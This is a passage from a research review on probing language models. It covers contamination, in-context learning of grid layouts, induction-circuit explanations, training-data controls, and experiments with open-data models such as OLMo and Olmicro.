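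### How new the task is

The paper gives three reasons for designing RePlace. Its states have a simple, modular structure, it is close to tasks that researchers already use, and each type of abstraction has a distinct set of states. None of these reasons concerns contamination, so there is no basis for saying that the researchers invented the task to avoid it. The new task was useful mainly because it let them calculate exactly which facts each level of abstraction requires.

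Because the problems are randomly generated and include unusual tasks, such as moving a small green petroleum from one box to another, exact contamination is very unlikely for the models in the study. Task contamination is more plausible. RePlace resembles the gripper problem, a standard exercise from a 1998 planning competition in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Cook borrows its setting and much of its wording from TextWorld, which is also public. Descriptions and solutions of both could easily have been in the training text of Llama 2 or Phi-3.

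Prompting failed, so any such exposure did not help these models much. They may still have been exposed, because a model can be trained on many gripper problems and be unable to write a correct plan for this version. Exposure matters less for the fine-tuned models, which all trained on thousands of RePlace problems anyway. It matters most for Phi-3-medium, because the claim about pretraining depends on what that model had learned beforehand.

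The researchers published the RePlace code and datasets in 2024, so developers may have trained later models on them. A current open-weight model might well solve Gripper from a prompt, which would provide the comparison that the study lacked, but success on the published problems could be due to contamination. Anyone repeating the experiment should generate new problems and vary the rules.

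## What probes find when the task is defined only in the prompt

Most of the open-weight models in the RePlace study failed when prompted, so Li, Cao and Cheung fine-tuned them. Other researchers have used the models as released and made the task much simpler. They give familiar words, such as "apple" and "sand", new relations within the prompt. The relations are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned them in training.

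### Words on a grid

The original version of this task comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, a title that abbreviates "in-context learning of representations". Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They placed 16 common, unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid. Two words are neighbours if they are next to each other in a row or column.
2. A program started at one word and kept moving to a random neighbour, writing down each word it reached.
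3. They gave this list to Llama 3.1 8B as its prompt and recorded the probability of each possible next word.
4. They saved the activations at a given layer and averaged them for each word over the last 50 words of the prompt, which left one vector per word.

The model's accuracy is the total probability it gives to valid neighbours of the last word. If it gives 50% to one neighbour, 30% to another and the rest to words that aren't neighbours, it scores 80%.

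The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the 16 vectors from layer 26 along the top two. As the prompt grew from 200 to 400 to 1,400 words, the plot came to look like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. They found similar results with a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30, and in four other models from the Llama and Gemma families.

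They measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the average vectors of two words and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the layout first and then uses it to make predictions. They also compared the PCA plot with the spectral embedding, a standard way of drawing a graph from its connections alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two main directions scored about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the honeycomb.

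A layout defined in the prompt doesn't necessarily replace what the model learned in training. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the top two directions still showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough examples, the model's predictions followed the shuffled ring. A researcher who looked only at the top two directions would have missed the structure that matched those predictions.

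Park and colleagues considered whether the model might just be copying. They compared its accuracy with that of a program that answers correctly once it has seen the current word before. For a graph of n words and a prompt of l words, they estimated this program's accuracy as

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

With 25 words, a program that copies perfectly after seeing a word once reaches 87% accuracy after a 50-word prompt. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which matched neither this program's curve nor that of one that needs to see the word twice. The researchers concluded that copying doesn't explain the result, but this comparison only rules out a perfect copier. Niu and colleagues' experiments with random tokens showed that real models copy imperfectly, and a circuit that copies more reliably as examples accumulate could also produce a slow start.

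### How copying could explain the result

Arditi argues that copying is enough to explain both the accuracy and the grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). An induction circuit copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, much as Gibson and colleagues' statistical induction head does. It needs two kinds of attention head, which a square of four words can illustrate:

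| | |
|---|---|
| apple | bird |
| milk | sand |

Suppose the prompt is "apple bird sand milk apple". At each position, a previous-token head adds information about the word before, so the activations at "bird" also record that "apple" came just before it. At the final "apple", an induction head attends to "bird" because it previously followed "apple", and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word. "Bird" is a valid neighbour of "apple" because each step in a walk leads from a word to one of its neighbours.

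The circuit doesn't use the fact that "milk" is also next to "apple", although the walk has just gone from one to the other. The accuracy measure doesn't detect this, because a model that puts all its probability on "bird" scores 100%. A model can therefore do this task perfectly by storing one successor for each word.

The previous-token heads could also produce the grid shape. Let a, b, s and m be the initial vectors for "apple", "bird", "sand" and "milk", all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, as long random vectors nearly are. Every pair is then about 1.41 apart (the square root of 2), so the vectors contain no trace of the square. In a long walk, "apple" follows "bird" about half the time and "milk" the other half. If the heads simply add the previous word's vector, the averages become

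apple: a + ½(b + m)

bird: b + ½(a + s)

sand: s + ½(b + m)

milk: m + ½(a + s)

Each word's vector has only picked up some of its neighbours' vectors, but this is enough to make it look as if the model has learned the layout. Neighbours are now exactly 1 apart, while diagonal opposites such as "apple" and "sand" are still 1.41 apart, so the four words form a square in the plot. The Dirichlet energy, which measures the fit, has also fallen from 8 to 4.

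Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. PCA showed no structure before the mixing and a clear four-by-four grid after one round. Llama's own activations also showed signs of mixing. When "math" followed "plane", for example, the activation for "math" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

To test the explanation, Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how strongly they behaved like each type on repeated random sequences. Arditi then switched off the top-ranked heads by setting their outputs to zero while the model read 1,400-word walks.

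| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% | Still present |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Just under 60% | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% | Disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | 85% | Not reported |

In the third row, the grid remained in the model's activations after the loss of 32 induction heads, but accuracy fell by more than half. The grid alone is therefore not enough for the model to do the task well, though the model might need both the grid and the induction heads.

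In the conference abstract, Arditi claims that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance, which is a stronger claim than the ablations support. Without the top 32 induction heads, the model still scored 40%, compared with about 19% for guessing among the 16 words, and it kept improving as the prompt got longer. The remaining accuracy could come from weaker induction heads or from a different mechanism.

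Arditi also acknowledges gaps in the explanation of the geometry. Real heads transform a vector before adding it, and a model has many layers of them. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 words, so collecting more examples of each word can't explain most of this delay. Something in the activations must keep changing as the prompt gets longer.

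### Evidence for a causal role

Park and colleagues had already run a preliminary causal test. In the activation of the prompt's last word, they replaced the coordinates along the top two PCA directions with those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Using three directions raised this to 68%.

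*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post by Ransome, an individual researcher, replicated the grid and tried removing it. Ransome used one fixed arrangement of words, found the three directions that captured most of the grid across ten walks, and deleted them from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and also deleting the grid directions reduced it to 20%, almost the level of guessing.

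Ransome concludes that the representation is an important part of how the model does the task, not a byproduct. Ransome misreports one of Arditi's results, saying that removing the induction heads destroyed the geometry, when only removing the previous-token heads did. The error doesn't affect Ransome's own measurements, but they are also compatible with copying.

In the four-word square, for example, two dimensions contain everything that distinguishes the four average vectors, so deleting them would make the averages identical. An induction head has to tell words apart to find an earlier occurrence of the right one, so it would do worse after this deletion even if no part of the model used the layout as a map. With 16 words, three directions contain less of the difference between the words, but still far more than three random directions out of 4,096. Park and colleagues' test has the same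 weakness. If changing the activation makes the model treat "apple" as "sand", a copying circuit will predict words that followed "sand". A better control would delete or change other directions that also distinguish these words but don't reflect the grid.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two competing graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations contained both layouts in separate sets of directions. When the researchers copied late-layer activations from a prompt with a clear preference for one graph, that preference transferred almost completely. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs also shifted the predictions, while other vectors of the same size and vectors derived from shuffled labels did not. They conclude that models infer structure and copy at the same time.

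The success of the added vector, with its controls, is the most persuasive evidence here. Copying late-layer activations would probably transfer the prediction however the model had reached it, because those activations are close to the output. Neighbour mixing might also leave traces of both layouts, because each word would follow neighbours from both graphs.

A task that plain copying can't solve provides a more direct test. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each position on a hidden four-by-four grid had four words instead of one, and the program picked one of the four at random on each visit. The researchers kept some pairs of words from neighbouring positions from occurring together in the prompt. The model still predicted these pairs, which a circuit that only repeats pairs it has seen could not do.

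This is good evidence that the model groups words by position, but the model could produce this result without a map of the whole grid. Words that share a position also tend to follow the same words, so neighbour mixing would make their vectors similar. An induction head that treated a similar word as a match could then predict an unseen pair.

### Using the layout for another task

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models can use the layout for anything beyond continuing the walk in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They call a representation "inert" in a given context if it can be decoded from the activations but the model doesn't use it there. They studied OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

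They first compared two prompt formats. In one, the walk was the beginning of the model's own answer, which it had to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first format but struggled in the second, even though their activations matched the layout about equally well in both. Prompts of 1,500 words didn't help. Copying may partly explain the difference between the formats. When the model continues a walk, the last word comes right before the prediction, so an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. In the second format, the tokens that mark the end of the user's message come in between.

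Their main test, adaptive world modelling, adds a second task after the walk. Suppose one column of the grid contains "lamp", "river", "stone" and "fork", from top to bottom. The prompt gives examples of a rule, such as "lamp" to "stone", and the model has to apply it to a new word. If the rule is "two steps down", the answer for "river" is "fork". These two words are never next to each other in the walk, so copying a word that followed "river" there gives the wrong answer.

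All the open-weight models did badly. They did best on the 16-word grid, where accuracy was around 40% for rules of one or two steps down. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33%. Only eight pairs of words fit the two-step rule on this grid, and the prompt shows six of them. Those six pairs use 12 of the 16 words, leaving three besides the word in the question, so guessing among those three would also score 33%. The models' 40% is therefore weak evidence that they used the layout at all.

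Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to infer the rule. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored over 75% on the 16-word grid, so they could often infer the rule when the layout was written out. A word's activations also reflected the layout less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, which suggests that the model did not carry the information over from the walk to the examples. A probe trained only on the walk would not have detected this problem.

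They also tested four closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With the coordinates in the prompt, both Gemini models were close to perfect, so they too could infer the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient, since an answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places.

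Turning off written reasoning sometimes improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance considerably, while limiting it often made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. Because the models are closed, it is unclear whether they failed to encode the grid or encoded it but didn't use it. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Demonstrations from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues got a more positive result in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They put complete demonstrations before the test problem, each with its own walk, examples of a rule and a correct answer. The rule was always "two steps to the right", but the layout of the words changed with each demonstration, so the model couldn't reuse an earlier one. The main experiments used three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and walks of 48 to 80 words.

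Accuracy improved for all three models on all five graph shapes as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32, though the gains gradually levelled off. Demonstrations helped even when they used a different graph shape from the test problem. But the linear probe recovered which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. From the probe alone, the researchers would have concluded that demonstrations made no difference.

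To find out what had changed, they removed the directions the probe relied on and measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped. They compared this with the drop from removing the same number of unrelated directions, keeping the change to each word's activation the same size. The extra drop from removing the layout was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. Removing the layout may also make it harder for the model to tell words apart, as in Ransome's experiment, but this should happen with or without demonstrations. The increase with demonstrations is therefore better evidence that the model used the layout than the drop in either condition alone.

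Demonstrations also caused the model to represent the layout in largely different directions, so probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. A researcher who applies one probe to several prompt formats could therefore mistake a change of direction for a loss of information. With demonstrations, the model also attended less to the examples of the rule and more to the walk, as one would expect if it was looking up the layout.

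These results are consistent with Lepori and colleagues' findings, because the test without demonstrations is essentially the same as theirs and performance was also poor. It is harder to reconcile them with another of Lepori and colleagues' results, which showed little benefit from a prompt that presented the task three times. Each presentation had a 500-word walk on a 25-word grid and three examples of the rule, and the words kept the same places throughout. Matsutani and colleagues point out that the fixed places might have let the model copy or eliminate answers across presentations. But such shortcuts should have raised accuracy, so they don't explain why it stayed low.

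Other differences seem more likely to matter. Matsutani and colleagues used up to 32 demonstrations and different models, and they counted the highest-scoring word on the grid as the answer, even if the model gave a higher score to a word that wasn't on it. Running both kinds of demonstration on the same models, with the same scoring, would show whether the improvement comes from changing the words' positions. Matsutani and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates, so higher accuracy doesn't directly measure how much the model uses the layout.

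### What a new layout leaves unsettled

Random layouts prevent a model from recalling the answer, but a researcher still has to test whether simple copying explains the result and whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

To test for copying, she can calculate how well a program that only repeats earlier steps would do on the same prompts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the word grid, marks the prompt lengths at which copying an earlier successor becomes possible. Accuracy beyond those points can't distinguish a model that copies from one that has a map, so she also needs items that copying gets wrong, such as the withheld pairs on the hidden grid or the two-step rule. She should also run the probe on artificially mixed vectors, as Arditi did with PCA. If the probe recovers the layout from those, its success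 on the model is weak evidence of anything more complex than mixing.

To test whether the model uses the layout, a researcher needs a question whose answer depends on it and an intervention that changes the layout without making the model confuse the words. For example, the researcher could change the activations so that "stone" and "fork" swap places, then check whether the model's answer for "lamp" changes from "stone" to "fork" while its answers about other columns stay the same. If a copying circuit had merely confused the two words, the model would probably make mistakes elsewhere too, such as when asked to repeat one of them.

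## Controlling the training data instead

A new task makes earlier exposure less likely, but the researcher still doesn't know which tasks her model was trained on. She can reduce this uncertainty by giving every model the same training on the task, training a model herself, or choosing one whose training text is public. All three have drawbacks, usually that the model is less like the large pretrained models she wanted to study, or less able to do the task.

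### Giving every model the same practice

Developers often prepare a model for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks without including any test items. They may add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or select text sources by how much each one raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that it distorts comparisons because some models have had much more of this training than others, though they don't regard it as cheating.

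They tested 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices at about that time. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same computation.

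Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and measured θ again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the size of the gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
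| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without added practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from a check on the method. The researchers gave copies of the older models some practice, which produced a gap much like the one between newer and older models. Fine-tuning both groups then removed it, and none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning hadn't made all models equal.

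The practice seems to have taught models a format more than particular answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave each possible answer. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised test items can't easily explain an advantage that appears only on the rewritten questions.

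The adjustment changed how model families compared. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends. A researcher comparing probes across families could also fine-tune every model on the same data, but she would then be probing the fine-tuned models rather than the original ones.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations

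Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about a topic such as baking, and others had learned to give risky financial advice or play a word-guessing game.

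The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The researchers translated δ into words with a method similar to the logit lens. For one of the baking models, the results included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model generated text. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

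To measure how much these traces revealed, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. GPT-5 identified the broad objective for 91% of the models when it had the traces and five test prompts, but for only 39% when it had 50 test prompts and no traces. Language models graded the answers, which adds some noise, but not enough to explain the gap.

Such a trace wouldn't necessarily mislead a probe. If fine-tuning added exactly the same vector δ to every hidden state, a linear probe would compute

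W(h + δ) + b = Wh + (Wδ + b)

The extra term is a constant, so it carries no information about which box the key is in, and a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model could absorb it into b and classify as well as before. But a probe trained on the original model could fail on the fine-tuned one because its threshold would be wrong, and the researcher might conclude that the model had lost the information. A probe meant to detect whether the model is treating a text as a planning problem might also give a positive result on any text.

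The more serious problem is that fine-tuning does more than add a constant to the scores. RePlace's colour experiment showed that it can make a fact recoverable because the task requires it. Equal fine-tuning works well for comparing how models score after training on a task. But researchers often use probing to find out what a model represented before that training, and fine-tuning changes those representations.

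Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text weakens the trace that fine-tuning leaves. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts reduced it substantially, and with 80,000 the effect on the model's writing was close to normal. But the models learned the intended false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. The practice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used cover many subjects, so they may leave less of a trace than 10,000 RePlace problems, though neither paper tested this.

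### Training a model from scratch

A researcher who trains her own model can decide what every symbol means. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols with no fixed meaning. Its task is based on finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the same set, like adding hours on a clock. For each sequence, a program randomly reassigns letters to the elements and writes out facts about which pairs give which results.

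Here is an invented sequence for a clock with three hours:

tt = r, tr = m, mr = r

The network's input contains only the letters. It has to complete further facts, and different questions require different strategies. The last column gives the network's accuracy on sequences of 50 facts that the researchers built to test each strategy.

| Question | Strategy | How it gives the answer | Accuracy (%) |
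|---|---|---|---|
| tr = ? | Copying | The sequence contains "tr = m" | 100 |
| rt = ? | Copying with the order reversed | "tr = m" gives m, if order doesn't matter | 98 |
| mt = ? | Recognising the identity | "mr = r" shows that m changes nothing, so the answer is t | 99 |
| rr = ? | Cancellation | "tr = m" and "mr = r" rule out m and r, leaving t | 97 |

Cancellation works because combining different elements with r always gives different results. A fifth strategy is to chain several facts together, but the network was much worse at this, with 60% accuracy.

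The main network had four layers and trained on sequences of 200 facts written with 16 letters. In sequences that long, it could answer about 90% of questions by copying. Todd and colleagues therefore tested it on facts that did not appear in the sequence in either order, and it was still almost always right. It also did nearly as well on eight-element groups that they had left out of training. This is strong evidence that it had learned more than a set of tables.

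They traced most of the copying to a single attention head, which attends to a matching fact and promotes its answer, even when that answer is wrong, such as when reversing the order isn't valid in that group. They also found a small set of directions in the activations that encoded which letters belonged to the group, and a probe could read the members from it. Replacing this part of the activations with the corresponding part from another sequence changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. This figure is less surprising because the researchers had optimised the directions to produce the effect, but the probe and intervention results agree.

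Networks that learn arithmetic with fixed symbols usually work differently. When "7" always means seven, a network can store facts about the number in that token's vector. Earlier studies found that such networks arrange numbers in repeating patterns, like positions around a circle, and use this geometry to add them. Todd and colleagues' network couldn't store anything useful about a letter because the letter's meaning kept changing. This comparison relies on other researchers' experiments, so it isolates the effect of fixed symbols less well than training two networks that differ only in whether their symbols are fixed.

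### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Pretrained language models learn from text that contains both symbols with a fixed meaning, such as "7", and symbols whose meaning changes, such as x, which stands for a different number in each exercise. Their vectors for numbers show the same kind of repeating pattern as those of the small arithmetic networks. A pretrained model might therefore use this stored geometry on a task that In-Context Algebra's network could solve only by comparing facts.

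Some findings from small networks carry over to large models. Arditi found heads in Llama 3.1 8B that copy much as those in small networks do, and Yang and colleagues found heads in Llama 3 70B that track the roles of words. But Li and Webb's networks switched from another method to using roles when the vocabulary grew from 100 tokens to 500. If such a small change in the training data can change the mechanism, a mechanism found in one small network is weak evidence of what a model trained on the web will do.

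Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a small transformer on 10,000 puzzles in which made-up functions rearrange coloured symbols. It solved 94% of new puzzles, and they identified the attention heads that moved each colour to its place. They offer this circuit only as a hypothesis to test in larger models. A researcher could use it to decide where to look in a Llama model, but would have to repeat the interventions in that model.

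Training on ordinary text with one part of the training signal removed gives a closer comparison. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the text used to train Pythia. For one model, they ignored errors on any token that it could have predicted by copying an earlier sequence, so that training did little to encourage copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the altered model with 13.3%. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference.

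The altered model could still do tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. Across 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the ability doesn't depend on learning to copy well. Both models failed about four times in five, which also shows how limited a model of this size is.

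The same design would work for contamination. A researcher could train one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset without any texts about logic-grid puzzles, then run the same probe on both. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference would come from the exposure. The computing power needed depends heavily on model size. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining a model with 275 million parameters takes about a day on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, while one with 2.7 billion takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university group could train the smaller model, but that model may not be able to solve the puzzles.

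### Using published data and checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops the OLMo models. *Olmo 3* claims traceability back to the training data for the flagship family, and the release includes checkpoints from every stage of training. In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five smaller models patterned on Pythia, with the training text and 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Unlike Pythia's layers, four-fifths of Olmicro's are recurrent. They carry a running summary of the text forward, whereas attention layers look back at earlier tokens, so findings about attention heads may not transfer to them.

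When a model's training data is published, a researcher can search the data for a task before probing the model for it. She can use the same word and meaning searches as for single test items, but she also has to look for the task's rules and worked solutions. Ai2 provides OLMoTrace, a tool that traces a model's output back to its training text.

Another approach is to estimate which texts influenced an ability. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty did this for social reasoning. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document shaped the answer to a test question. Their study, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), covered 5.68 million documents in 576 categories of topic and format. It found that different parts of the training text influenced answers to reasoning questions and knowledge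 questions, even within the same field. To check the estimates, the researchers made the model unlearn some of the influential topics. The categories are too broad to show whether a model has seen a particular kind of puzzle, but the method could find relevant texts that share no wording with the task.

Checkpoints let a researcher compare probes from before and after the model met the task. Olmo 3 offers a ready-made case, because Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in the data for the third stage of its fine-tuning but not in the data for the second. A researcher could take the versions from the end of each stage and do the following:

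1. Divide the puzzles into those with copies in the third stage and those without, matched for size.
2. Train a new probe on each version of the model, using other puzzles, to recover an intermediate quantity such as the owner of the house on the left.
3. Measure each probe's accuracy on both groups of puzzles.
4. Subtract the improvement on puzzles without copies from the improvement on puzzles with copies.

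The subtraction matters because the third stage also changed the model in other ways. If the probe's accuracy rose from 60% to 72% on copied puzzles and from 60% to 68% on the others, the estimated effect of the copies would be

(72 − 60) − (68 − 60) = 4 points

This would miss any benefit that spread to puzzles without copies. Olmo 3 improved almost as much on unseen MuSR stories as on those it had trained on, so the same subtraction would give an effect of only 0.6 points there. To measure task contamination, the researcher needs a second copy of the model that has never been trained on the task.

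A clean "before" checkpoint is harder to find for a task that is common on the web, because examples will appear throughout pretraining. Abilities also improve for reasons other than exposure to examples of the task. Ai2 describes a study of successive OLMo checkpoints in which mathematical skills tended to appear in roughly the order that schools teach them, even though most of the training text was shuffled. A probe that starts to work between two checkpoints may therefore reflect a general skill that developed between them.

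### Inserting a task on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the task to the training text themselves. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* reports an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed in two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and modular addition (where sums wrap around, as on a clock). Versions of the tasks ranged in frequency from one example every ten batches to about 1,000 examples per batch, where a batch is the group of texts a model processes in one training step.

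Only the larger models reliably learned the rare versions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models briefly learning from a rare example, then losing most of what they learned while training on common text. So finding a task in the training text doesn't establish that the model learned it. A probe could show an effect of exposure in a larger model but not in a small one trained on the same open data.

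Other experiments, such as those with MATH problems and MuSR stories, have inserted test items or reworked versions of them into the training data. All of these experiments measured the models' performance, and none tested whether a probe could recover an intermediate quantity. LogitTrace, by He and colleagues, came closer because it reads the model's layers. But it is designed to detect signs of memorisation, so it can't show whether exposure makes a quantity like Ana's house easier or harder to recover.

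The missing experiment is feasible with Olmicro. A researcher could write 2,000 puzzles of a new type and continue training from a published checkpoint in three ways: on ordinary text alone, on the same text plus 1,000 of the puzzles with their solutions, and on the same text plus 1,000 solved puzzles of an unrelated type. She would then train the same kind of probe on each model and test it on both halves of the 2,000. A higher score on only the 1,000 puzzles used in training would indicate that the model had memorised them, while a rise on both halves would indicate that it had learned the task. The third model would show how much of the rise comes from practice with puzzles in general. Most of the text in each run would be ordinary, so the trace that Minder and colleagues describe should be weak.

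### When the open-data model fails

The main drawback of open-data models is that they may be unable to do the task. Ai2 says that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, and Niu and colleagues found that the Pythia models became unreliable on anything much harder than copying. The newer families are considerably better, but Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes Olmo 3 as the best fully open model at its release but behind the top frontier models.

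Larger open-data models are starting to appear. According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the research institute IFM released six models in September 2026, with up to 375 billion parameters, along with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its founder said openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive", but he was describing his own product. The largest model needs far more hardware to run and probe than most academic groups have.

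Before rejecting a smaller model, a researcher should check whether it fails because of the format. Pythia's MMLU score is a poor measure of its knowledge, because choosing an answer by letter is a separate skill in which it has had little training. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the full text of each answer avoids this problem without changing the model. For a RePlace problem, the researcher could test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct next action than to the alternatives, which is easier than writing the whole plan.

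If that doesn't help, a modest amount of fine-tuning on practice questions may be enough. The older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested began to score above chance on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M. Fine-tuning makes it uncertain again where a representation came from. But if a probe recovers Ana's house before fine-tuning, the researcher can search an open-data model's pretraining text for puzzles that might have created the representation.
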